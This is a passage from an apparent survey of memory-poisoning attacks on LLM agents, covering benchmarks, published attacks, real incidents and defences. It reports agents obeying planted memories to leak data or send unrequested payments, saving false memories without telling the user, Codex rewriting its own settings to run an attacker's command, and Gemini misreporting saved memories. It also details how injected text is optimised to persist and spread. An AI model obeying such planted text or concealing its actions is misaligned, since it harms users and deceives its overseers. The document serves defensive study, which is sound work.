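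Tool results may be an especially effective way to poison an agent's memory. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that memories written from tool results corrupted agents' behaviour more often than memories written from user input. Their benchmark is called MemPoison, the same name as the attack by Wang and colleagues.

### From observation to record

Each task in MemoryDojo is a separate session. Let x_t be the user's request in session t, and M_{t−1} the memory as the previous session left it. The agent starts by retrieving some context:

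c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

where ρ is whatever search the memory system uses. The agent then alternates actions a and observations o until it gives a final response r_t. The whole session is

τ_t = (x_t, a_{t,1}, o_{t,1}, …, a_{t,K}, o_{t,K}, r_t)

When the session ends, the memory system updates the store:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

The attacker's text p arrives at the end of one observation. Since observations are part of τ_t, U receives p along with the rest of the session. Depending on the system, U may copy the session, summarise it, extract facts from it or link it to older records. The attack continues only if U's output still contains some version of p.

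A plain chatbot has no U, so the text couldn't affect the next conversation. A single-pass system can retrieve a poisoned document many times, but it never writes to the store, so deleting the document ends the attack. If an agent has a memory, deleting the original page or email leaves the saved copy in place.

### The benchmark and its main results

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues built 155 trajectories, each a sequence of tasks that share one memory. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. In 93 trajectories, every task comes from the same domain. Another 31 mix domains, and the last 31 repeat those mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations. The attacker wants the agent to do something specific, such as send an email to a certain address, transfer $10 or recommend a certain hotel. GPT-5.6-Luna powered the main agent, did the memory systems'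 processing and judged the results.

Write success means that at least a fragment of the attacker's text, possibly reworded, is in memory after the session in which the agent read it. Retrieval success is the share of later tasks for which the agent retrieves at least one such fragment. This criterion is much looser than the one in the AgentPoison tests, where every retrieved record had to be poisoned. End-to-end success is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The benchmark also reports the share of runs in which the agent does so at least once.

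The attacker's text came in a plain version and an optimised one. GPT-5.6-Sol produced the optimised version by rewriting the text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from a practice environment with different tasks and tools. An attacker doing the same must know or guess which memory system the victim uses.

The table covers the single-domain trajectories. Each cell gives the result for plain text and then for optimised text, in percent.

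| Memory system | Write success | Retrieval success | Attacker's aim achieved, given retrieval | End-to-end success | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 / 97.9 | 89.8 / 93.4 | 23.4 / 47.1 | 21.0 / 44.0 | 45.7 / 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 / 100.0 | 33.4 / 30.6 | 23.2 / 30.4 | 7.8 / 9.3 | 24.7 / 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 / 95.7 | 64.9 / 72.2 | 23.6 / 64.1 | 15.3 / 46.3 | 16.7 / 50.5 |
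| Mem0 | 60.8 / 77.4 | 56.7 / 71.7 | 13.9 / 29.3 | 7.9 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 / 98.9 | 86.2 / 92.8 | 23.7 / 32.1 | 20.4 / 29.8 | 38.7 / 66.7 |

When the poison was plain text and the memory system was A-MEM, the agent retrieved some of the poison for 89.84% of later tasks and did what the attacker wanted in 23.39% of those. The attack therefore succeeded end to end in 21.0% of all later tasks (0.8984 × 0.2339). Optimising the text raised retrieval only slightly, to 93.37%, but doubled the rate at which the agent did what the attacker wanted after retrieving the poison, to 47.13%. This raised end-to-end success to 44.0%.

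The test made retrieval rather easy. A-MEM saves one note per session and retrieves up to five. The memory started empty, and most trajectories had only five or ten tasks. Based on the published trajectory lengths, the store held five notes or fewer for about 58% of later tasks, so the agent could have retrieved every note in those cases.

With all five systems, the agent was more likely to obey plain text in the session where it read the text than on an average later task. Optimising the text reversed this for all five. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the optimised text immediately in only 4.3% of runs, but did so at least once later in 30.1%. An operator who checked only the session in which the agent read the text would miss most of these attacks.

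### What each system stores and returns

Graphiti saved the poison almost every time but retrieved it for only about a third of later tasks. *Zep Using Knowledge Graphs to Power LLM Agent Memory* (2025) explains that Graphiti keeps the raw input in records called episodes and extracts entities and the relations between them. According to Zep, the company behind Graphiti, a search returns the extracted material rather than the episodes. In MemoryDojo, a search returned up to ten facts about relations. In one banking run, the episode contained the attacker's text word for word, but the facts the agent received did not include it.

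This protection is a side effect of how Graphiti searches, and an operator who added raw episodes to the results would probably lose it. When plain poison did get through, the agent acted on it about as often as it did with A-MEM.

Mem0 often loses the poison earlier, because it saves only extracted facts. Some of the plain text survived in 60.8% of runs. Mem0 returns up to 20 results, so whatever it saves is easy to retrieve. But the agent acted on retrieved poison only 13.9% of the time. Perhaps extraction removed the wording that made the text sound like an instruction, although the benchmark didn't test this.

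AgentPoison almost always failed on Mem0 because its meaningless trigger had to survive extraction. An instruction can survive as long as its meaning is kept, which may be why the optimised text did much better here, at 21.0%.

A-MEM keeps far more of the session. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, describe notes that contain the original text c, along with keywords K, tags G and a description X, all written by a language model. The embedder turns all of this into a single vector:

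e = E(c, K, G, X)

If the agent reads the attacker's text during a banking task, the resulting note is still mostly about banking, so a later banking request is likely to retrieve it. The attacker doesn't need a trigger, because the legitimate part of the note makes it relevant to the later request.

Memora extracts facts too, but it can follow a link from a fact back to the episode it came from. In one example, a search returned 12 facts, and Memora followed their links to retrieve seven episodes. One of those episodes was poisoned, and a filter that checked only the direct search results would have missed it.

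Letta includes its core memory in every session, whatever the request, which seems to make the attack nearly all-or-nothing within a run. With plain text, the attack worked at least once in only 16.7% of runs but on 15.3% of all later tasks, so it must have worked on a large share of the tasks in those runs. The poison presumably had little effect unless it got into core memory.

Timing also mattered for Letta. When the agent read the optimised text halfway through the trajectory instead of at the start, end-to-end success fell from 46.3% to 6.7%, perhaps because core memory already held other content. With A-MEM, the success rate fell only from 44.0% to 31.9%. Order shouldn't matter in the same way for a memory that stores separate episodes without merging them, and *MemForm* (2026) found that changing the order alone was not enough to poison such a memory.

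Optimised text also worked on models it was not written for. With Memora, the end-to-end success rate was 48.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.6-Luna, the model used to develop the text. But agents did not always act on the poison they retrieved. With Letta and GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent retrieved poison for every later task and acted on it in 15.1% of them.

### Persistence and propagation

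The original poisoned record may stay in memory and be retrieved again, which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues call persistence. Later sessions may also create new poisoned records or add poison to old ones, which is called propagation.

Suppose the shop's agent retrieves a planted note about emailing refund details to an outside address, and follows it. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the session record, so the agent doesn't save the note again. But the record includes the agent's actions, so it shows the agent sending the email. In a later session, the agent may retrieve this record and take it as evidence of how the shop normally works.

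A-MEM offers another route. After it adds a note, a language model may revise the descriptions, keywords and tags of similar older notes. If m_n is the new note and m_j an older one nearby, the update is

m_j* = LLM(m_n, other nearby notes, m_j)

and m_j* replaces m_j. A clean note could therefore pick up part of the attacker's message without the agent ever acting on it.

The following figures are for A-MEM and cover only the tasks for which the agent retrieved some poison.

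| Poisoned records retrieved (%) | Plain text | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 60.3 | 37.2 |
| Later only | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| Both | 31.7 | 49.6 |

With optimised text, 62.8% of these retrievals included poison from later records. An operator who traced the attack to the first session and deleted only that session's records could therefore leave a lot of poison in memory.

Optimisation increased the share of retrievals with later records for all five systems, by between 15 and 31 percentage points. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several poisoned records can reinforce one another by making the instruction look like an established requirement. That would fit agents' tendency to copy retrieved records. But the additional records could also be a result of obedience rather than its cause, since an agent that obeys more often will leave more records of having obeyed.

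### Mixed tasks and fuller memories

The attack was less effective when tasks from all four domains shared one memory. End-to-end success ranged from 2.7% to 14.3% across the memory systems. With A-MEM, success was 22.3% on tasks in the targeted domain and 3.5% on the others. The agent still retrieved poison for 66.0% of those other tasks, so it usually ignored instructions that had little to do with its task.

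The researchers then ran the same mixed tasks with a memory that already contained an average of 48 harmless conversations, or about 500 messages. They ran each of the 31 trajectories once for each of the attacker's four aims, for a total of 124 runs per memory system. Each cell shows the percentage without the earlier conversations, then with them.

| Memory system | Retrieval success | End-to-end success | Runs affected at least once |
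|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 / 38.0 | 8.2 / 4.7 | 46.8 / 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 / 5.3 | 2.7 / 1.5 | 25.0 / 12.9 |
| Letta | 55.7 / 7.9 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 37.9 / 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 / 19.4 | 6.4 / 2.6 | 32.3 / 21.8 |
| Memora | 74.4 / 44.2 | 8.4 / 5.3 | 60.5 / 45.2 |

End-to-end success fell to between 0% and 5.3%. For A-MEM and Memora, the drop was entirely because the agent retrieved the poison less often. When the agent did retrieve some, it still acted on the poison about 12% of the time. Letta fell from the highest success rate to 0%, which again suggests that its core memory is hard to poison once it contains other material.

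With Memora, the attack worked on 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of runs. If each task had carried an independent 5.3% risk, the attack would have worked at least once in about 59% of runs, given the lengths of the trajectories, so the successes were somewhat clustered in particular runs.

The attack also generally weakened over time. In the mixed trajectories without earlier conversations, it succeeded less often once more than 30 tasks had passed since the agent read the text than in the first ten tasks. The exception was Letta, where the success rate stayed at around 15%. But a few intervening sessions may not weaken the attack much. In *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code followed an injected rule only five percentage points less often after four unrelated sessions.

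### Repeated exposure in Zombie Agents

MemoryDojo's attacker gets one chance to reach the agent. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the attacker can only publish web content, but in its experiments the agent visits the attacker's page repeatedly.

One of their targets is a sliding-window memory, which keeps only the most recent text:

M_{j+1} = Truncate(M_j ⊕ C_j, L)

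Here C_j is the latest session, ⊕ joins the texts, and L is the maximum length. An ordinary injection disappears when newer text pushes it out of the window. The attack avoids this by instructing the agent to keep revisiting the attacker's page, which puts the instruction back into memory each time. The instruction stayed in memory throughout 20 unrelated tasks. The attack depends on that page, so taking it down or blocking its address should stop the agent from reloading the instruction.

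If the memory system uses retrieval, the attacker surrounds the instruction with sentences on many subjects so that different requests will retrieve it. The agent can also save more copies of the instruction on each visit, which makes retrieval more likely.

The main experiments in *Zombie Agents* use repeated exposure, although the abstract describes a one-time injection that becomes a persistent compromise. The agent first completed tasks designed to lead it to the malicious page, three for the sliding window and 300 for a retrieval store with 3,000 entries. The 300 tasks left about 240 copies of the poison in the store. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious. An agent could plausibly visit a popular documentation site 300 times, but the attacker would have to get their text onto such a site and keep it there. *Zombie Agents* also describes a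 medical agent and a shopping agent that each needed only one exposure, but gives no success rates for them.

The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved its raw history. The rate fell to about 12% when the agent saved written reflections, and to between 3% and 15% when it saved refined lessons. Yang, He and colleagues say this reduction is not a valid defence. They are right that 15% is far too high for an agent that can run commands, but rewriting the history still stopped most of the attacks. Mem0's results in MemoryDojo suggest that an attacker could regain some of the lost success rate by optimising the text for the memory system.

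### One exposure, rehearsed in advance

In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), Zang, Wang and colleagues do this kind of optimisation before the victim sees anything. Their attack, PipePoison, tests drafts on local copies of agents that the victim might be using. They assume the attacker knows what subject the user will ask about but not the exact question, and never contacts the victim's agent or gets feedback from it. The agent has to encounter the finished text only once.

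Improving one stage of an attack can weaken another. When Zang and colleagues tested four earlier attacks, changes meant to improve retrieval reduced write success from 59.4% to 47.3%. Memory systems also rewrote the text as they saved it, which reduced retrieval success from 93.1% to 77.9%.

PipePoison therefore scores each draft on writing (w), retrieval (r) and use by the agent (u), with each score between 0 and 1, and calculates three losses:

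ℓ_w = 1 − w

ℓ_r = w(1 − r)

ℓ_u = wr(1 − u)

The losses add up to 1 − wru, so each is the part of the shortfall from complete success that comes from one stage. If w = 0.8, r = 1 and u = 0.3, the losses are 0.2, 0 and 0.56. The next draft would then be written to make the agent more likely to use the memory, with the same requirements for writing and retrieval.

When the attacker's local copy matched the victim's agent, PipePoison's end-to-end success averaged 73.4% across 12 combinations of memory system and agent software. Without poison, agents gave the attacker's intended result in 0.35% of cases. On set-ups the attacker had not rehearsed on, success was between 58% and 74%. Rehearsing longer to meet a stricter standard for the finished text raised success to 91% on a matching set-up, but lowered it to between 46% and 58% on three that did not match.

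Zang and colleagues also adapted earlier attacks to the same conditions. These included MINJA, the sleeper memories from *Hidden in Memory* and GhostWriter from *When Agents Remember Too Much*. The best of the adapted attacks, MemMorph, averaged 54.3%. The adapted Zombie Agents attack averaged only 18.7%, but it lacked the part that lets the attack spread, so its score isn't a fair measure of the original.

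PipePoison's success rates are much higher than MemoryDojo's, probably in large part because its attacker has an easier goal. In one PipePoison example, the attacker plants a false budget for a family celebration, and the user later asks what the budget is. MemoryDojo's attacker usually wants the agent to send an email or a payment that nobody requested, and the benchmark counts every later task, whatever its subject.

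*MemHarmBench*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues, found a similar difference. Once the agents OpenClaw and Claude Code had saved a malicious rule from outside content, the rule changed their later decisions in 59% to 76% of cases. The rate was about 85% for rules that corrupted code, data or settings, but only 35% for those meant to disrupt operations or waste resources. Getting an agent to save a rule might be harder outside the test, because the test's task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention and allowed a second prompt if the first failed.

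A large memory also did less to stop PipePoison, which still had an end-to-end success rate of 59% to 69% with 3,000 harmless memories in the store. PipePoison's poisoned memory had to be retrieved only for questions on the subject it was written for, whereas MemoryDojo tested the poison on many kinds of task.

Eight defences reduced PipePoison's success rate to between 41% and 66%. Finding and merging contradictory memories worked best, reducing it to between 41% and 48%. Giving less weight to older memories also helped. After 100 further sessions, the success rate was 49% to 59% when those sessions were on the same subject and 57% to 66% when they were not. A planted note about refunds should therefore lose influence sooner in a shop that handles refunds every day than in one that rarely does.

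## Deployed assistants: sleeper memories, disclosed flaws and real-world use

MemoryDojo and PipePoison ran in set-ups that researchers built for testing. In a commercial assistant, the vendor writes the system prompt, decides how an uploaded file appears to the model, and may have trained the model to distrust what it reads. *Hidden in Memory* comes closer to these products by imitating the set-ups of several assistants, following a false memory from a document into a later session, and repeating some of the attacks on live websites.

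### Planting a sleeper memory

The attacker controls part of a document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a report to summarise, and adds text that gets the assistant to save a false memory about the user. The memory has no effect until a later request makes it relevant, hence the name "sleeper". In the shop, the false memory might be that the owner wants a copy of every refund record sent to an outside accountant.

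The researchers wanted one template that would work with any document and any false memory. A language model proposed drafts, criticised the ones that failed against a small model, and tried again. The researchers then tested the 30 best drafts on two Claude models and kept the most successful one.

If the victim's memory system searches by similarity, the attacker can also reword the memory to make it easier to retrieve. Let Q be a set of requests the user might plausibly make, and C(m) the rewordings of memory m that keep its meaning. The attacker picks the one closest to those requests on average:

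m* = argmax over m′ in C(m) of (1 / |Q|) Σ_q sim(m′, q)

This serves the same purpose as AgentPoison's trigger search, but the attacker doesn't need the victim's embedder. The researchers reworded memories using one company's embedder and tested similarity search with another's.

The tests used 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. In 500 of them, the memory was meant to change what the assistant says, for instance by inventing a favourite brand, a political view or an illness. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, for instance by making it send data to an outsider or leave a liability clause out of a job offer.

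### Which assistants saved the memory

In some products the assistant decides what to save, while in others a separate memory manager reads the conversation and decides. The table shows write success for both designs, in percent.

| Model | Conversation: assistant saves | Conversation: manager saves | Action: assistant saves | Action: manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
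| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

A separate manager made the attack harder, probably because the text had to get past two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, especially when the memory concerned an action. It was also the most likely to tell the user about the attack. When it saved no conversational memory, it openly refused 41.9% of the time, whereas the other models usually ignored the planted text without comment. An open refusal warns the user that something is wrong with the document.

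The software around the model strongly affected how often it saved false memories. GPT-5.5 saved 97% of them in a set-up imitating OpenAI's, but only 3% in a Claude-style one and 1% in a Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 36% in the Claude-style set-up and 77% in the OpenAI-style one. A vendor could therefore change the rate a great deal without retraining the model. The imitations relied partly on leaked or reconstructed system prompts, so the real products may behave somewhat differently.

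### Related and unrelated requests

The researchers next mixed the planted memories with harmless ones and opened a new session in which the document was absent. Half of the new requests were related to the planted memory and half were not. A separate model picked out the memories that seemed useful for each request. It retrieved the planted memory as follows:

| Type of memory | Related requests (%) | Unrelated requests (%) |
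|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 90–95 | 3–8 |
| Action | 94–98 | 13–18 |

This selectivity helps the attacker because the memory appears when it can serve the attack and mostly doesn't appear otherwise. A trigger in AgentPoison has a similar effect, but here the user's ordinary request is the trigger.

Other retrieval methods were less selective. When an embedder fetched the five closest memories out of 40 to 60, it returned the planted action memory for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests. Perhaps most of the harmless memories were about the user's personal life, which would leave the planted one as the closest match for almost any work task. According to *Hidden in Memory*, ChatGPT and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, skip retrieval and put every saved memory into the context.

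With the memory in context, the models used it in 42% to 85% of related conversations and 60% to 89% of related agent tasks. They used it in 0% to 6% of unrelated conversations and 6% to 17% of unrelated agent tasks. Agents acted on the planted memory in 27 of 30 server-administration runs but only 5 of 54 social-media runs.

### Slanted answers and harmful actions

The two types of memory allow a fairly direct comparison between a chatbot-like harm, a slanted answer, and an agent-like one, a harmful action. The table shows end-to-end success for related requests when a separate model retrieves the memories, in percent. (DeepSeek was not part of this analysis.)

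| Model | Slanted answer | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0 | 66.0 |

*Hidden in Memory* summarises these results as ranges, 41.0–73.9% for answers and 3.0–66.0% for actions. Claude's 3.0% makes actions look much harder to cause than they were for the other four models, which lie between 60% and 66%. Both GPT models were more likely to take a harmful action than to give a slanted answer.

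Claude's 3.0% is three cases in 100. Claude saved only three of the action memories, but the system later retrieved all three and Claude acted on them. When the researchers placed action memories in the store themselves, Claude acted on them in 60% of related tasks. Its protection came almost entirely from refusing to save them, which fits the earlier result for Claude Opus 4.6 on Hermes Agent.

Both kinds of harm depend on memory, so neither column describes a plain chatbot. The scoring also differed between the columns. A conversation counted as a success if the memory influenced the answer even slightly, and an action counted even if the agent only attempted it.

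Harmful actions can be the bigger problem even if attacks rarely cause them. A user can question a slanted answer, but an agent may have sent a file before anyone reads its output, and the file can't be recalled. Expected harm is the success rate multiplied by the average damage, so for Claude Sonnet 4.6, harmful actions would be the greater risk if the average one did more than 52 / 3, or about 17, times as much damage as the average slanted answer. Sending the shop's customer records to a stranger easily does more than 17 times the damage of a biased recommendation for a soft drink, but it might not do 17 times the damage of medical advice based on an invented illness.

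### Tests on live products

The researchers also uploaded 25 documents by hand to each of four live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. In some runs, Gemini reported saving a memory that didn't appear in the user's saved memories.

For the live tests, the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded against the same model in the laboratory, so the results do not estimate how often a new attack would work. For example, Claude saved all six action memories they tried on its website, although it had saved only 6.5% of such memories in the main experiment. The live tests show that the imitated set-ups were close enough to the real ones for successful attacks to carry over. The researchers checked only whether the live assistants saved the memories, not whether the assistants later used them.

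*Hidden in Memory* also doesn't require the attack to go unnoticed. When Claude did save a false memory, it often said so in its reply, and an attentive user could have deleted the entry. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. Their attack, MemGhost, sends the victim's agent a single email and counts as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, doesn't tell the user, and behaves differently in a later session.

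MemGhost's email comes from a model trained against a local practice agent, with no feedback from the victim. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and Sonnet 4.6. Its false memories were facts and preferences, the type that Sonnet 4.6 already saved fairly readily. Agents like these can also check an inbox on a schedule while the user is away, so the user may have no conversation to watch.

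### Agents that keep their memory in files

OpenClaw and Claude Code keep much of their memory in ordinary text files, which the agent can edit as it works. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (September 2026), Huang, Zhang and Jia tested whether a document could plant a rule in those files. The agent first read an otherwise harmless quiz question that contained the attacker's text. Later, the user asked for an everyday task, such as creating a calendar event. The planted rule was to leak information while doing the task, for example by inviting the attacker to the event.

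On average, the rule got into memory in 66.9% of attempts on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw. In later sessions, it caused a leak in 81.7% of tests on Claude Code and 55.5% on OpenClaw. Claude Code's leak rate is higher than its rate of saving the rule, so the later sessions presumably started with the rule already in memory. If so, multiplying the averages gives rough end-to-end rates of 55% for Claude Code and 41% for OpenClaw. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the Claude Code figures apply to Anthropic's software but not its models.

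Plain text got into memory more often than a PDF did (91.4% against 61.9% on Claude Code). Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the agent's context, while opening a PDF requires a tool call whose result the agent is more likely to treat as untrusted. The plain-text tests therefore resemble a user pasting in the attacker's words, so the PDF figures are probably a better guide to an attack from outside.

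As in MemoryDojo, the effects of the attack often appeared only later. With Qwen3-Max, Claude Code leaked information in 6.4% of first sessions and 70.0% of later ones.

Huang and colleagues also report that harmless sessions in between caused no consistent decline in the leak rate. The rate did not fall at every step, but after five such sessions it was lower in all eight combinations of agent and task, by an average of about 14 percentage points. The size of the drop varied widely. Leaks through calendar events on Claude Code fell only from 96.7% to 93.3%, while leaks through forms fell from 86.7% to 50.0%. A planted rule seems to weaken a little with use, but an operator could not count on it disappearing.

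### MemoryTrap

Cisco found a more direct route into Claude Code's memory files. The version it tested copied the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, where the model treated them as highly authoritative. The attack began when a user asked the agent to set up a software project and approved installing the packages it needed. A script in one package then overwrote the memory files for all of the user's projects and changed settings so the effect survived a restart. In the demonstration, the poisoned agent advised storing a secret key in shared source code without warning of the danger.

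Claude Code version 2.1.50 no longer puts the user's memories in the system prompt, which Cisco says significantly reduces the problem. Anthropic told Cisco that it regards the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

That is a reasonable view of how the attacker gets in, since the attacker's code is already running, as with *MemoryGraft*. But poisoned memory also lets the attacker influence the code that the agent writes long after the user has deleted the package. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler, who calls the method MemoryTrap, warns that one poisoned memory might also spread to other users and agents. Cisco's published demonstration stayed on one user's machine.

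### Planted preferences in the wild

The clearest evidence from outside research settings concerns advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with a request for a summary, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included health and finance. All 31 were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and free tools for making the buttons were available online.

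This attacker needs one click from the user and no other access. The request then arrives as the user's own message, so a model that has learned to distrust text in documents would have less reason to refuse it. The sleeper attack has to work around that distrust because its request arrives in a document.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many worked. It found the prompts in links sent by email, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business ruined by biased investment advice, are hypothetical.

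Nine months later, O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, reported a more reassuring view from David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, who said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations came from researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals. Dozens of companies have tried to plant a preference, but that is very different from planting a memory that makes an agent send money or data.

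### A hijacked action

The nearest real case of a hijacked action became public in October 2026 and involved a planted instruction file, not learned memory. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security company Forever Security found the malicious file on a customer's computer. Coding agents look for such files by name and follow them as the developer's standing instructions. This one was written to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped it.

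In the company's own tests, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless program in its place. Codex first changed its own settings so that every later session on that computer, in any project, would run the attacker's command. This change persists much like a poisoned memory, but it doesn't depend on the agent selecting anything to remember. A different file that the researchers wrote for Claude Code worked about half the time.

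The attack works only if the user opens the agent in the Downloads folder and, for Codex, has worked there before. Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* adds that the vendors have no bug to fix, because the agents are meant to obey such files. Both articles rely on Forever Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, so they count as one source.

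None of these accounts describes a criminal who planted a memory and later gained from an action it caused, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Microsoft could find the advertising prompts because their wording was visible in links that passed through its email systems. A false memory planted by a private document leaves no such evidence, and the victim may notice only that the assistant seems to know their preferences.

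## MPBench: the ways into an agent's memory and which defences cover them

Advertisers tried to reach assistants' memories through a button, MemGhost used an email, and MemoryTrap used a software package. To close such routes, an operator first needs to know which ones the agent has. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a June 2026 paper by researchers mostly at Huawei Canada, traces how outside text gets into an agent's memory and introduces MPBench, a benchmark that tests attacks on each route.

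### Four ways to write to memory

The researchers describe a memory system as a store S, a write function W and a retrieval function R:

W: C → S and R: Q → P(E)

W turns the agent's current context, C, into a change to the store. R takes a query from Q and returns a subset of the stored entries E. An outside attacker can't edit S or call W directly, but can supply part of W's input, because C includes every web page, email and tool result the agent has just read. Neither function records where text came from, so when R returns an entry, text written by a stranger looks the same as text written by the owner.

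W can run in four ways, which the researchers call write channels. They differ in what starts the write and what decides its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Harmless example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A request to remember something | The request itself | The owner asks the agent to remember that the shop closes at noon on Saturdays |
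| Standing policy | Anything the agent reads as it works | The model's reading of a rule in the system prompt, such as to save relevant information | The agent reads that a courier doesn't deliver on public holidays, and saves this |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary of the session | The summary of a long conversation notes that a customer wants the blue mug, not the green one |
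| Experience to procedure | A completed task, a new workflow or a recovery from an error | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | The agent works out how to match a parcel to an order without an order number, and saves the steps |

The first is the easiest to restrict, because the software can require that any request to remember something appear in the user's own messages. In the other three, the model infers what to save, so there may be no request to block.

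### Nine weaknesses

The researchers list nine weaknesses that let outside text through these channels. Each suggests something an operator can check.

| Level | Weakness | Channels | Question for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It can't reliably separate instructions from data | Instruction | Can a request inside a web page start a write? |
| Model | It loses track of which source a statement came from | Policy, compaction | Does the software record sources, or does the model have to remember them? |
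| Prompt | The rule for saving is vague | Policy | Does the rule list what the agent may save? |
| Prompt | The instructions for summaries treat all sources alike | Compaction | Do summaries leave out or mark outside text? |
| System | Nothing checks an entry before it reaches the store | First three | What could reject an entry? |
| System | All sources share one context | First three | Can the agent read outside text separately from its other work? |
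| System | Outside text can affect when compaction happens | Compaction | What else is in the context when the agent summarises it? |
| System | Nothing checks a new procedure | Procedure | Who sees a procedure before the agent uses it? |
| System | Revising a procedure can entrench a bad step | Procedure | Can the operator compare and restore old versions? |

Only two of the nine are in the model, so upgrading the model alone leaves most of them in place. An upgrade can still help, because in the earlier test on Hermes Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted planted advice far better than other models did in the same software.

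### Six attacks on two agents

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases in six classes. Three classes use text with a recognisable pattern: an explicit command to remember something, a command that takes effect when the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes", and a claim repeated so often that a summary is likely to include it. The other three disguise the attack as legitimate content: a plausible false fact, an invented record of a successful task, and a task with a bad step that the agent saves as part of a procedure.

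The researchers tested OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both running GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. After each session, a language model judged whether the attacker's instruction was in memory. The researchers then started a new session and made a request on a related subject. "Retrieval success" is the share of successful writes after which the agent's response reflected the planted instruction, so it measures behaviour, despite its name. Multiplying it by write success gives an end-to-end rate. Each cell shows write success, retrieval success and their product, in percent.

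| Attack | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open command | 18.3 / 44.2 / 8.1 | 42.7 / 86.3 / 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.9 / 13.8 / 9.4 | 76.0 / 92.8 / 70.5 |
| Repeated claim | 45.1 / 11.3 / 5.1 | 85.2 / 69.9 / 59.5 |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3 / 5.9 / 0.5 | 64.5 / 42.1 / 27.2 |
| Invented past success | 31.7 / 11.7 / 3.7 | 73.3 / 35.5 / 26.0 |
| Bad step in a procedure | not applicable | 58.3 / 61.7 / 36.0 |
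| Average | 34.3 / 17.4 / 5.3 | 66.7 / 64.7 / 42.7 |

The write success rate was about twice as high on Hermes Agent as on OpenClaw, but the end-to-end success rate was eight times as high. The researchers attribute this to two design choices. Hermes Agent saves to memory more freely, partly because it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to call a search tool to retrieve its memory. They conclude that agents that write and retrieve more readily are easier to poison.

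This is plausible, and it fits the MemoryDojo results, where Graphiti's narrow search results kept much of the poison away from the agent. But two agents are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. A stronger test would change only the saving rule in a single agent. There is also some doubt about how OpenClaw works, since *Hidden in Memory* describes it as putting every saved memory into the context. The two accounts may concern different versions or memory files.

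Multiplying the two OpenClaw rates gives only an approximate result, because the two columns probably cover different numbers of cases. If 8.3% of 600 false facts got into memory, that is 50 entries, and no whole number out of 50 gives the reported 5.93%. For email, Slack and web pages, MPBench also gave the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of through a tool, and real agents often get no such warning.

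On Hermes Agent, disguised attacks got into memory almost as often as the others (65% against 68% on average), but they succeeded end to end about half as often (30% against 56%). This may be because an agent can ignore a false fact more easily than a command.

### Poisoned procedures

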